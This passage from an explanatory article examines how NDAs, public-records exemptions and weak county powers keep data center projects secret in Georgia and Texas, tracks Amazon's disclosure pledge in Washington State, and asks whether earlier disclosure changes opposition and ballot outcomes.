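But a public pledge may have more effect than the private release Herndon received. Burdette was afraid of how OpenAI would react, whereas a commissioner dealing with Amazon can now cite Garman's post as evidence that the company accepts open discussion. The commissioner may still worry that angry residents will drive the company to another county. Officials also lose the excuse that an NDA forbids them to talk, so those who stay silent have to defend that choice to voters.

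### Secrecy without an NDA

Public-records exemptions can keep important facts hidden long after everyone knows which company is involved. Google's data center in Douglas County, west of Atlanta, had been open for years when the county's development director, Chris Pumphrey, spoke to WSB-TV. He still could not say "Google", and told the station that "for a long time you couldn't mention the company being here".

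WSB-TV later obtained the Google water agreement with all the specific water requirements redacted. The station also could not get the water figures for a Microsoft data center, and in one agreement officials had removed the company's name.

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, told the station that companies had to protect "proprietary and competitive information". Companies can make that argument without an NDA, and economic development exemptions like Kentucky's remain available.

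Georgia, unlike most states, requires companies to include their proposed water use in development plans. Residents of Coweta County therefore know that the developer of Project Sail, a proposed data center, expects it to need 6 million gallons a day, about six times what the water tower in Newnan holds. Google has also published its water consumption in Douglas County, reporting in its sustainability report that 366 million gallons evaporated there. If one developer has to state its demand before approval and Google publishes its consumption afterward, there seems to be little reason to keep the number in a water contract secret.

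Monroe County, Georgia, refused to sign an NDA that Google requested after buying land there. 41NBC's *Google’s NDA request in Monroe County sparks privacy concerns* reported that the county attorney, Ben Vaughn, told commissioners the state's Open Records Act would override any such agreement. But the act's exemptions still apply to Monroe County, so the main benefit of refusing is that commissioners and staff can talk.

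Georgia agencies can also still discuss business deals in closed sessions, although any approval of a deal that affects public revenue must take place in public. In Effingham, officials were careful not to put many details of the talks in writing, where a public-records request could have reached them, and Herndon spoke to OpenAI by video.

Companies can still hide their names. The Effingham project had a second code name, "Project Camellia", and the company that signed the agreement was Octans GA LLC, a Delaware affiliate of OpenAI. Developers can also keep their tenants' names from officials, and a consultant's NDA like the one in Wharton County, Texas, may still bind people who know those names.

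### Texas counties with little to disclose

Officials in Texas face another limit on what they can tell residents, because most counties there have no general zoning power. A company that buys land outside a city may not need the county's permission to use it for a data center. Much of rural Texas therefore has no rezoning vote, which is often residents' best chance to question a project in the approval sequence described earlier.

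Mason McCallister, a realtor in Grayson County, about an hour north of Dallas, saw survey markers near his home in 2025 and suspected a data center. County agendas didn't mention one, and several local officials told him they knew nothing. He searched property records, mapped the companies contracting with his neighbors, and found a power plant permit from a company that shared an address with Black Mountain, a Fort Worth energy and digital infrastructure group. In March 2026 he drove 100 miles to a town hall on a different project, where Black Mountain's chief executive confirmed that it was exploring a data center near his home. This account comes from the Texas Tribune report *While data centers boom in Texas, their plans stay shrouded in secrecy* (Goldenstein and Foxhall, 2026).

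Art Arthur, a Grayson County commissioner, said that nobody had presented anything to the county government. "I don't know that there has to be," he added. "That's the scary part." If he is right, banning NDAs would not have helped McCallister, because the county had nothing to tell him.

A Texas county can learn more when the company wants something from it, usually a tax break. County leaders told Goldenstein and Foxhall that they feel pressure to sign tax agreements because they see no other way to make companies give details. Tanner Crutcher, who leads Delta County's government as county judge, said counties should not have to offer abatements to get that information.

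NDAs can keep local officials from learning about a project before they vote on it. In 2025 Hood County's commissioners approved a letter supporting a property tax waiver for a company whose identity was not public. They had questions about the company, but an economic development official from the city of Granbury said an NDA barred her from answering. The commissioners unanimously rescinded the letter in January after a public outcry. If the official had been free to answer, the commissioners could have considered the project before supporting the tax break.

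Hood County also rejected a data center developer's concept plan for lacking enough information about where the water would come from, and the developer sued. A county that asks for the right facts may therefore still have to defend its refusal in court.

Other public bodies in Texas hold some of the missing information, but residents have trouble getting it. Some municipal water providers have refused requests, citing a state law that protects individual customers' accounts. The state's grid operator knows who is building many of the projects and how much power they could use, but considers project-level data private. State law requires larger data centers to report their water use, but fewer than one-fifth of the 341 on the state's list responded in 2025.

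At least 34 Texas counties have asked the state to make more information available. Governor Greg Abbott wrote on August 3, 2026, that regulators should deny projects that do not disclose their ownership, power and water use, tax breaks and efforts to limit local effects. His office did not tell reporters whether the public or only the state would see those details.

Some inquiries that stay secret never become a problem for residents. The Red River Authority, a water agency, signed an NDA with a potential data center developer in February and denied its application in May because there was not enough water. Its general manager said a proposal that moved forward would have gone before the board in a public meeting. The example supports the industry's case for confidentiality while a company finds out whether a site is feasible. But residents already under severe water restrictions might have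 wanted to know about the request.

### Amazon's proposals in Washington State

Amazon's plan for West Richland, in southeastern Washington, is an early example of how the company acts after its pledge. The developer Trammell Crow bought nearly 1,000 acres there in July 2026. KIRO 7's *AWS emerges as buyer behind $264M West Richland data center land deal* (2026), citing the Tacoma News Tribune, reports that Amazon confirmed to the city on November 2, a month after Garman's post, that it was the buyer behind the $264 million deal. The city posted the news on Facebook and announced an Amazon open house for November 19.

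The city named Amazon before anyone had filed for a permit for the campus, which could have as many as 21 buildings. Residents learned the company's name earlier in the process than people in Pima County, where it became public the month after the supervisors voted to sell the land. They also had more time than residents of Caddo and Bossier parishes in Louisiana, where the state announced Amazon's campuses only weeks before construction was due to start.

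The improvement may have little to do with the pledge. There is no report that West Richland's officials had signed an NDA or that Amazon released them from one. Amazon may have been ready to go public because the land purchase was complete. Trammell Crow's role had kept Amazon's name out of the sale for about four months. If the city did not know who the buyer was until November 2, ending NDAs would not have led to an earlier announcement.

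Residents still had questions after learning the company's name. *Three Big Questions About the Amazon Data Center in West Richland* (98.3 The KEY, 2026) lists three that a local radio writer still had after Amazon's meeting. In *Amazon plans its first data centers in Washington state*, Stiffler (2026) reported that residents near the proposed campuses want to know about electricity costs, water use and effects on their neighborhoods.

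The other proposal, a $4.8 billion data center in Walla Walla County, is a poorer test. People were protesting against it on October 4, two days after the pledge, so Amazon's role was probably public before Garman's post. The dispute there is over the review. The Daily Chronicle's *Amazon’s Walla Walla data center plan sparks tension between protesters, local officials* (2026) reports that critics want the county to require an environmental impact statement, while county officials say the project is a good fit for the industrial zone.

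### Whether earlier disclosure changes the outcome

Adrian Shelley, who directs Public Citizen's Texas office, thinks developers now have an incentive to hide that a project is a data center for as long as possible. He told Goldenstein and Foxhall that organized opposition is more likely the sooner people know. If he is right, earlier disclosure should lead to more rejected projects, or at least to more changes before approval. Earlier disclosure could also reduce opposition, because secrecy is one of the reasons for it. National figures on opposition do not show which effect is larger.

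The most widely cited count of data center projects blocked or delayed by local opposition comes from Data Center Watch, which is run by the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, from January through March 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion from April through June, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

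The total combines projects that opponents stopped with projects they only slowed down. It also depends on judging that local opposition, rather than a shortage of power or money, stopped or delayed each project. Data Center Watch sells the project-level data, and its free summary does not explain how it makes that judgment. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, put halted investment in the third quarter at $64 billion, but halted investment may not be the same as projects blocked or delayed, so the three figures are not reliable evidence of a trend.

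None of these totals separates projects with NDAs from projects without them. Because NDAs are common, many blocked projects would have had one even if secrecy had no effect on opposition. The count fell by 40 percent in the quarter after Microsoft gave up NDAs, but that doesn't isolate the effect of NDAs either, because the pledge covered only one company and many other things changed that spring.

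Data Center Watch (2026) reports in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that governments are also increasingly adopting moratoriums and other restrictions before developers propose anything, when there is no project to hide. Fear of secret negotiations may be one motive, but a council can also act early because it has seen what happened to power bills elsewhere.

The local ballot measures of November 3, 2026, show how unpopular data centers have become. Voters favored limits in 40 of 41 contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), an analysis for the election site Ballotpedia. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, including 17 full or partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They defeated 13 measures that would have helped data centers or expressed support for them, including four rezonings in Wilmington,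 Ohio.

The 40 results are less uniform than the total suggests. Nine measures were nonbinding, and Ohio alone had 21 of the 41, according to Trapnell's Newsweek report, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Redbud Consulting's results tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), sorts the answers to each question into "Restrict" and "Allow" to add up differently worded measures. This is a reasonable way to count wins, but it gives an advisory vote the same weight as a ban. Even the bans are hard to classify. Trapnell names five Ohio communities that approved outright bans, while Bonatesta counts three full bans in the state and counts bans with narrow exceptions separately.

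The communities that voted were not a random sample either, since a measure usually reaches the ballot because residents organized or a local government expected a fight. Voters also had many reasons to support limits. Trapnell lists water and electricity demand, the amount of land used, noise and pressure on local grids. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. Secrecy may have made voters less willing to believe reassurances on these subjects, but the results cannot show how often this happened.

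Two of the contests suggest that secrecy does not decide the vote. Janesville, Wisconsin, told residents about a possible data center before it signed an NDA, yet they still voted to require voter approval for any project over $450 million on the site. Harwood, North Dakota, where a state senator had complained that residents got late notice of a data center, was the only place where voters sided with developers, defeating a proposed review requirement. Two towns do not prove much, particularly since Janesville's measure was about a single site and Harwood's was about how to review certain developments.

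Voters may reject a deal when they know who the developer is, as they did in Ashville, Ohio. They voted not to uphold a summary of terms for the village's negotiations with EdgeConneX, a data center company. Disclosure gave them something specific to vote on, which is valuable even when the developer loses the vote.

A better test would compare similar proposals and record when residents learned the end user's identity, the water and power demand, and the tax break. It would also have to include projects that succeeded without a fight. That comparison would be hard to make in Virginia, where at most six localities in Bonds and Newby's study had no NDA. It could become easier if Amazon keeps its pledge and Meta goes on using NDAs, because researchers could then compare the two companies' new projects, including how long residents had between learning the basic facts and the first binding vote.
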